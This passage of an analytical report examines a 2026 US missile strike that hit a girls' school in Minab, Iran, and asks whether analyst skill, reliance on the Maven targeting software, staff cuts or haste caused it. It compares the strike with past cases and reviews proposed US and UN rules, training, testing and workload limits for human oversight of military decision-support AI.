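No one from a civilian harm mitigation team, which maps civilian presence around targets, reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

### The attack and the unreleased report

Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three missiles on the compound and estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were present. The New York Times (2026) collected evidence that points to a precision strike on the school at about the time of the attacks on the naval base, so the missiles probably hit where planners had aimed them.

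Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, a total of 182. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities reported at least 175 dead in March. Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for everyone killed, so part of the confusion may come from the same number being used for both children and all deaths.

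Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. But by early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

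CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews. If so, most of the analysts still working on Iranian targets had no chance to learn from the mistake.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November elections. No report had appeared by early December. President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to say what happened.

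In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times, and concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, Zee News reports. The UN findings concern the legal duty to verify targets and do not establish which American analyst saw which image.

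### Whether a more skilled analyst would have stopped it

Officials first described the strike as ordinary human error. In March they told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. RUSI also classifies faulty historical data as a human error rather than a machine error.

This explanation seems to make skill decisive, but Albergotti adds that reviewers who had only old photographs would have had little reason to doubt the target. How far that excuses them depends on how old the photographs were. According to The New York Times, targeting officials used imagery that was seven years out of date. Such an image would date from about 2019, when the school already had its pitch and play markings, and a skilled interpreter who looked closely could probably have recognised them.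 CNN's sources said that the data on the base were more than ten years old. An image of that age might have shown the new wall, but a wall inside a military compound does not make a building a school. (The accounts are compatible if the written record was older than the picture.)

Someone who read Persian could have found the mistake another way. The school's website gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit of the Revolutionary Guard navy. A business listing included a photograph of the alley with a sign for the girls' school. An analyst who looked up the brigade to confirm the target might have come across the school.

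The search would have taken minutes, and the reviewers may have had that long. The number of reviewers is unknown, but if ten had shared 1,000 targets and each had worked 12 hours a day for the last two days, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is enough time to search for a name but not to investigate every oddity.

#### Bad data

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it almost certainly targeted coordinates the military already had. If the error was in the data, even an experienced analyst would have repeated it unless they looked beyond the existing record.

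The 2019 remark shows that the necessary skill existed. If the commenting tool had been linked to the target database, a novice could have read that the building seemed to be a school. But a link might not have been enough, since several later reviews also left the entry unchanged. Those reviewers may have lacked the skill to spot the school, or they may have seen it but lacked the authority or a procedure to correct the record. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns, and the answer would help show which explanation is right.

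#### Too much reliance on AI

The clearest sign of automation bias is the expectation that Maven would flag stale intelligence. If staff assumed that an unflagged record was current, they failed to act because Maven did not prompt them. Skill at reading images would not have corrected that assumption, but knowledge of how AI tools fail might have. An analyst who knew that Maven had not checked a record's age would have had a reason to check it.

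Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often it raised false alarms.

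CNN reported that warnings existed and commanders ignored them, which is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for a warning. The alerts may have been in the databases but not reached the people using Maven, or there may have been too many to be useful. Much of the intelligence behind the first targets was over ten years old. If, say, 400 of 1,000 records carried an age warning and two of those 400 concerned places that had become civilian, a commander who read every warning would still not know which two to remove until an analyst had checked all 400.

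Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can examine more imagery and search the internet. A later test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gives reason to doubt this. Vals showed leading models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall was visible, and asked them to mark military targets. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials when told the images were real, more often than any other model.

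The test was simplified and does not show that any of these models contributed to the strike. Vals also counted any box that covered the building as a mark, so some marks may have been boxes around the whole compound. But a recent photograph was clearly not enough to keep the models from marking the school. AI might do better at a different task, such as comparing photographs from different years or searching for the school's name.

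#### Cuts in staff and the decision to hurry

Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Unlike targeting analysts, these specialists start by looking for civilians near a site, so they are more likely to search for schools and less likely to repeat the assumption in the target record. One of them might therefore have been a better last check than a more experienced targeting analyst.

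But the officials said that the review did not take place also because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. Having more specialists would not have helped protect the school if nobody consulted them. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

The commanders' haste limits the value of expertise in a similar way. By CNN's account, commanders had already chosen to disregard the record's age, so an analyst at the last step who reported that it was ten years old would have told them nothing new. To save the pupils, the analyst had to find out that the building was a school. That would have been a much stronger objection, and Albergotti's sources said that the military would have removed a known school from the list.

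A more skilled analyst would probably have had a good chance of catching the error with a recent photograph and 15 minutes. With only the target record and a few seconds, the chance would have been small. The officials who described the inquiry did not say which situation was closer to the one the reviewers faced. They did say that no single decision caused the strike, so replacing one person was probably not the only way to prevent it.

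### The Vincennes, the Patriots and Kabul

Three older cases, each the subject of an official inquiry, involved different combinations of human and machine error. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

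Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Fogarty concluded that, after one operator reported a military code, stress and expectation led the crew to unconsciously distort later data to fit an attack.

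Trusting the machine more would have saved the airliner, so training this crew to doubt computers in general would have been a mistake. They needed to check their own belief against the altitude readings, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the review of the inquiry recommended examining a way to display this.

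On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification equipment, which could have contradicted the Patriot, had also failed. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed the system's performance, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board called for operators to have more involvement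 and control.

These crews followed their training. More practice of the same kind might have made them faster but no better at recognising a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled. An operator could therefore spend most of a long career practising agreeing quickly with a system that is usually right.

Before the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. Neither the one-minute deadline nor the misleading machine label was a factor in this case. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. It led the Biden administration to build up the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, according to the Los Angeles Times.

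Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The staff linked intelligence about a white Corolla to the wrong car, then interpreted ordinary stops and the loading of containers as preparations for a bombing. Said also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

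Experienced people with hours of video made this mistake, so skill at watching footage and extra time are not enough when everyone starts from the same belief. They had neither knowledge of Ahmadi's job and habits nor a colleague whose task was to find an innocent explanation. Someone who knew he delivered things for an aid group would have understood the same stops differently. The Minab record had a similar effect, since a reviewer who already believes a building belongs to the navy has little reason to wonder about a football pitch.

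### The errors that analysts catch

All four cases are known because the checks failed. When an analyst recognises a school and takes it off a target list, there is no strike, no inquiry and usually no public record. Case reports therefore cannot show how often analysts' expertise prevents such errors, and can even make it look useless.

Suppose experienced analysts approve 5% of the wrong targets they review and novices approve 30%. If the experienced group reviews 2,000 wrong targets and the novices 200, 100 errors get past the experienced analysts and 60 past the novices. Someone who studied only the failed strikes would find an experienced analyst behind most of them, even though the experienced group approved wrong targets at one-sixth the novices' rate. The bias would be larger if commanders gave the hardest cases to the experienced analysts.

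Hindsight also distorts investigations, because an investigator who knows that the building in Minab was a school sees the wall and the separate entrance as obvious clues. An analyst looking at a thousand sites may see many new walls, most of them around buildings that are still military. To judge whether the wall should have alerted analysts, investigators would have to count how many other targets had similar changes but had not become civilian. They would need similar counts for the aircraft in 1988 and the car in Kabul, but nobody has published how many similar cases the same crews or staff judged correctly.

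The public rarely learns that an analyst spotted an error. It knows about the analyst who wrote the remark in 2019 only because the strike happened anyway. If the remark had reached the target database, the school would probably have come off the list, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies would have heard of the remark.

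## How oversight procedures deal with analyst skill and AI error

No rule, including the existing rules on military AI, required a civilian harm review of the school in Minab. Governments wrote most of the military AI rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, whereas Maven recommends targets for a person to approve.

### Which texts cover decision-support systems

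| Text | Legal force | Covers decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | No, only weapons |
| US joint targeting doctrine | Guidance to US forces | Indirectly, as part of the targeting process |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN expert group's report (September 2026) | Non-binding | Perhaps, if the software feeds an autonomous weapon |
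| House defence bill, section 1524 | Not yet law | Yes |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Not yet law | Yes, if forces use the AI in targeting |

Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the central requirement of Directive 3000.09, that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". It also calls for realistic testing and for training in what a weapon can and cannot do, but neither clause helps an analyst who checks Maven's detections, because that analyst is not operating a weapon.

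Joint targeting doctrine applies to that analyst because it governs the process regardless of which software the staff use, and Army targeting cells work within it. But vetting, its main safeguard against misidentification, is optional.

The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing analyst skill. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. They agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration sets no standard for how much training is enough, and no one checks whether governments provide it.

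A UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), recommended realistic simulations, understandable displays, training in the weapons' limitations, and measures to prevent automation bias "as much as possible". The group adopted its final report in September 2026. By then the United States, Russia and other states had weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

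The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's list of the deletions does not include the clauses on training and automation bias. But training operators in a weapon's limits is hard if nobody has to establish how reliable the weapon is.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgment. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said the report's references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

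The new text might still cover some of the software that analysts use. Earlier drafts of its definition of an autonomous weapon required the weapon and its components to be functionally integrated, but the final wording requires only that they operate together. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that analysis software in a network could therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can supply one with data. The software might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, though the United States has not ratified that treaty. On this reading, a detector that sends a truck's position to a pilot falls outside the definition, but it might fall inside if it sends the position to a drone that attacks on its own.

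Some scholars of the law of war argue that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because armed forces present them as aids to a person who formally decides. In their view, the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, the systems' errors and people's cognitive biases could together lead to violations of the duty to take precautions in attack, which includes verifying targets. The combination matters most because a fast tool with a moderate error rate produces many mistakes and leaves reviewers little time to find them. Reviewers with plenty of time may catch an inaccurate tool's errors, and hurried reviewers may do little harm if the tool is very accurate.

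People usually reply that the law already binds whoever approves the strike. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The test is sensible, but investigators apply it after people have died. It may also favor officers who know less, because those who have never learned how a detector fails can more easily claim that trusting it was reasonable.

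### The bills before Congress

Both chambers of Congress drafted rules for decision-support systems in the 2026 round of the annual defence authorisation bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the two versions and the senators' bills behind them. The House version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called extending the directive to mission planning a "big change".

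The Senate version is more specific about the people who check the AI. Operators would have to complete proficiency training, and the Pentagon would have to train personnel to question or override a system's output, or disengage the system. It would also have to test systems in realistic conditions and keep a repository of their failures. Another Senate provision, from Mark Kelly, would write the 2023 directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That would make the directive harder to abandon, but would not by itself extend it to analysts using Maven.

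The Pentagon also wants a new directive. Emil Michael, its research chief, told senators in May that the current one "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. These examples suggest he wants rules suited to greater autonomy, not closer review of what analysts approve.

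None of this was law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

Just Security points out that the senators' proposals do not settle how much time, information and independence people need for their involvement to work as a safeguard. These conditions matter most to a reviewer, and even the strongest clauses leave them out. An officer could apparently comply by taking the required course and keeping the power to override the software, even while approving 300 recommendations in a shift without opening the files.

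### Training and certifying analysts

Training should reduce error by making analysts better at identifying targets and by teaching them when an AI tool is likely to be wrong. Certification lets commanders know which analysts have met a standard, but the US Air Force's certificates cover measuring coordinates and estimating collateral damage, not identifying targets.

Most of the senators' bills focus on teaching operators the tool's capabilities and limitations, and Kelly's would add specialised training in working with machines. Just Security notes that none of the bills describes what effective training should contain or how it should deal with automation bias. A separate bill from Kelly and Tom Cotton, the WARP Act, would have the Pentagon study which jobs AI affects most and whether people in them keep their skills. Such a study would be useful because the colonoscopy studies settled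 little about loss of skill.

There is better evidence for the value of skill at the task itself than for courses on how AI fails. Task skill helped experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and even a short lesson seems to improve it. The main evidence for courses on AI failure is the West Point comparison, which could not separate the effect of the cadets' education from that of their greater skill at recognising aircraft. An armed force that buys only a short course on AI therefore spends less on training, but has less evidence that it works.

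In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found scant evidence that the Pentagon was keeping its AI users sharp or monitoring how AI affected them. The finding rests largely on one unnamed former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat. The official said that, given the hurry, "maybe that hasn't been put in place", and guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help daily users.

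An Anthropic official said the company had not validated that its model could reliably compile target lists. If nobody else had done so, instructors could not have told users how often such lists were wrong.

A certificate would be better evidence of an analyst's skill if earning it required a test on cases with known answers, first without AI and then with a tool that was sometimes wrong. Analysts would need to retake the test regularly, since the software and opponents' methods change.

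### Testing a tool where forces will use it

Testing a tool under the conditions in which it will be used would reveal a failure like that of the overconfident Air Force program before analysts had to catch it case by case. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already evaluates its models, and finding a fault can lead to a repair. Developers retrained Maven's models for Ukraine, for example, after users discovered a problem during the war rather than in testing.

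A short reading note from the Royal Australian Air Force reports that unnamed experts warn the Pentagon lacks the staff and facilities to verify fast-changing AI independently. The amount of testing required makes that plausible. To be 95% confident that a detector mislabels fewer than 1% of civilian trucks, testers would have to show it about 300 of them without an error. If one truck in 1,000 is a drilling rig, a random sample of 300 would contain no rigs about three times in four. Testers would therefore have to add unusual vehicles on purpose, and they would need someone with regional knowledge to tell them which ones.

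Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to this, because it would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin's bill would have banned autonomous weapons from acting without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could have waived the ban only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. How strict that comparison is depends on which errors count. Suppose a test includes 100 launchers and 900 civilian trucks. An operator misses 16 launchers and marks 27 trucks, for 43 errors, while the system misses 2 launchers and marks 40 trucks, for 42. The system passes even though it endangers about 50% more trucks. The Senate's defense bill keeps the ban but drops the waiver, and so presumably drops the comparison too.

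*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recommends sending data and evaluation teams to the regional commands that use these systems. It also recommends deploying new decision-support tools in command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and developers get feedback. Its case studies are about planning air missions and resupplying ammunition. Staff can send more shells if a new tool sends some to the wrong depot, but if commanders tried out a tool for nominating targets in the same way, its early mistakes would harm civilians.

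### A second analyst and planted errors

A second analyst who has not seen the AI's answer can give an independent opinion, and a disagreement can prompt closer study. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, sometimes without seeing each other's opinion. American target vetting has a similar purpose, but the outside agencies check a function already recorded in the target folder, so they know the answer they are being asked to confirm.

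Two analysts looking at the same old photograph of a naval base may both overlook a school, even if the AI's label is hidden. For their mistakes to be independent, the second analyst needs to use a different source and work without seeing the AI's label. For Minab, a Persian speaker with a web browser might have added more than another image interpreter.

A full second reading doubles the work. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would save effort by sending only uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review. This would catch errors in outputs the tool rates as uncertain, but not errors it makes with high confidence.

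Commanders could cover that gap by also sending a random sample of approvals to a second analyst. In the invented district described earlier, the novice approved 221 people, of whom 149 were civilians. A second analyst who checked only 22 of those approvals would come across about 15 civilians on average, which should be enough to make a commander stop using the list.

Staff can test analysts by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and recording whether the analysts approve them. Airport security software similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. People tend to overlook things they rarely encounter, and a good tool's errors are rare, so planted errors may help analysts stay alert. They also give analysts prompt feedback, which real strikes seldom do.

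Planted errors would need careful design, however. Many of the Australian trainees stopped trusting labels altogether after they spotted a wrong one, so a commander who planted too many errors, or didn't reveal afterwards which ones were planted, could lead analysts to ignore a good tool. The software would also have to withdraw each planted target as soon as an analyst approved it, before it could reach anyone with a weapon.

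Small tests would misjudge some people. Suppose a commander plants 20 errors and passes anyone who approves no more than two. If experts approve 5% of wrong recommendations and novices 30%, about 8% of the experts would fail and 4% of the novices would pass by chance. If one recommendation in every 50 contained a planted error, each analyst would have to review 1,000 to complete the test. The test would also cover only the kinds of error its designers had thought of. After Minab, the designers could include former barracks that are now schools.

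### Labels, records and limits on workload

Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions. Israeli commanders reportedly received reports that did not make this distinction. The strike-approval experiment suggests that such labels would make officers warier of AI recommendations, but officers would still need the skill to find the errors.

A more useful label would give the date of the underlying image and list the other findings based on that image. An officer reading the well-driller's folder could then see that the summary only repeated the detector's label and the ranking.

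Labels would also help investigators if they were kept on record. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions. With such records, Central Command might have been able to say whether AI had helped select the strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Just Security criticises the bills for giving little guidance on what information investigators would need.

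A cap on the number of targets per reviewer would help preserve enough time for each check. There is a precedent in medicine, where US regulations let a laboratory technician examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. The case for a similar rule in targeting is indirect, resting on accounts of analysts repeatedly clicking "accept" and on the calculation that a hurried expert can do worse than a careful novice. None of the Senate proposals addresses the pace of operations, and Just Security says the US military tends to resist limits on it.

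Yet a cap need not slow a campaign much. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets a day and two people must each spend ten minutes on every one. The checks take about 333 hours, or a day's work for 28 people on 12-hour shifts. A targeting cell of 20 could not do this, but 28 reviewers is few compared with the 2,000 staff that Maven is said to have made unnecessary. Finding 28 people who can interpret the images and know the region would be harder than paying them. A cap also does not ensure that reviewers use the ten minutes well.

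### Civilian harm mitigation teams

Civilian harm mitigation teams begin by looking at the civilians near a site, so they should be less likely to make the same mistakes as targeting analysts. According to Just Security, the policies behind the American teams formally remain in place, but resources have fallen drastically since early 2025.

The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had started shutting down its civilian harm reduction programme, although the law requires it to maintain one. Lawmakers confronted Army leaders with the finding at a House hearing in May, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The programme has reportedly lost about 90% of its staff, the same proportion that Central Command's team lost before refilling a few posts.

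Meanwhile, more of the military was getting access to Maven, whose output these teams might have checked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. In March of that year, the Pentagon moved to make it a permanent programme.

Supporters of the teams sometimes understate how hard it is to tell whether they reduce deaths. Comparing deaths before and after the cuts would not settle this, because the war with Iran also began after the cuts and brought far more strikes. A fairer test would give a team a mixture of sound targets and past mistakes, without saying which were which, and count how many of each it objected to. Targeting analysts could take the same test, to show whether the teams' different starting point leads them to find different errors.

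None of the Senate bills would systematically require a civilian harm assessment for AI systems. Kelly's bill would protect the civilian harm office in the Pentagon's policy staff, but that clause is unconnected to the bill's AI provisions.

### Software that rechecks old intelligence

After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It will help only if commanders heed its alerts. Whether they do will depend largely on its rate of false alarms, which nobody has published.

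Suppose 20 of 1,000 recorded targets have become civilian sites, and the software flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Of its 116 alerts, 18 would be correct. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take 29 hours of skilled work. A commander in a hurry might ignore all the alerts because most are false, but could instead leave all 116 targets off the first day's list until an analyst cleared them. That would delay 98 lawful strikes and keep 18 civilian sites safe in the meantime, without requiring extra analysts that day. How much the software protects civilians therefore depends heavily on whether a strike can proceed before an analyst has checked the alert.

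### The argument over speed

The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for using it lawfully. Assigning responsibility this way doesn't show whether those people had the time or knowledge to notice a mistake.

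*As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth also argued that the United States has to stay ahead in AI, and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a court filing in June that the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Speed can also help civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that large staffs and careful procedures did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They also want to shorten the 72 hours that planning a day's air missions usually takes. If families move into an empty barracks during those three days, a faster cycle leaves less time for the target record to become outdated. But this works only if someone looks at the site again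 before the strike, because reusing a ten-year-old record more quickly does not make it more accurate.

Critics argued the opposite on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that examines human rights issues but does not write bills. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One witness, Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston, called for specialised training. The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) were all researchers or advocates, with nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir to respond.

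An article in War on the Rocks proposes a middle way between the two camps. It accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of review and also use AI at full speed, and concludes that they should redesign the review rather than slow the tools. Governments would agree in advance which judgments must remain human. AI would then help with oversight by finding relevant precedents, warning of allies' concerns and acting as a "live red team" that raises legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommended strike.

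The proposal would make the most difference where reviewers now see only evidence in favour of a strike. A red team that had to suggest an innocent explanation for the driller's truck might well propose "drilling rig", the guess that the first system discarded. The red team would need different data, because one that read the same target database as Maven would have found the same naval base in Minab. A different model would also be preferable, although even different networks tend to make similar judgements.

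The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and it treats this as a problem for designers to solve. Solving it completely would be difficult, because when one AI identifies the truck as a launcher and another identifies it as a drilling rig, someone with the same skill as before still has to look at the image and decide. At 1,000 strikes a day, commanders would have to hold back every strike with an unresolved objection, which would slow the campaign and defeat the proposal's purpose, or let some go ahead without an answer, which would leave the driller at the same risk as before.
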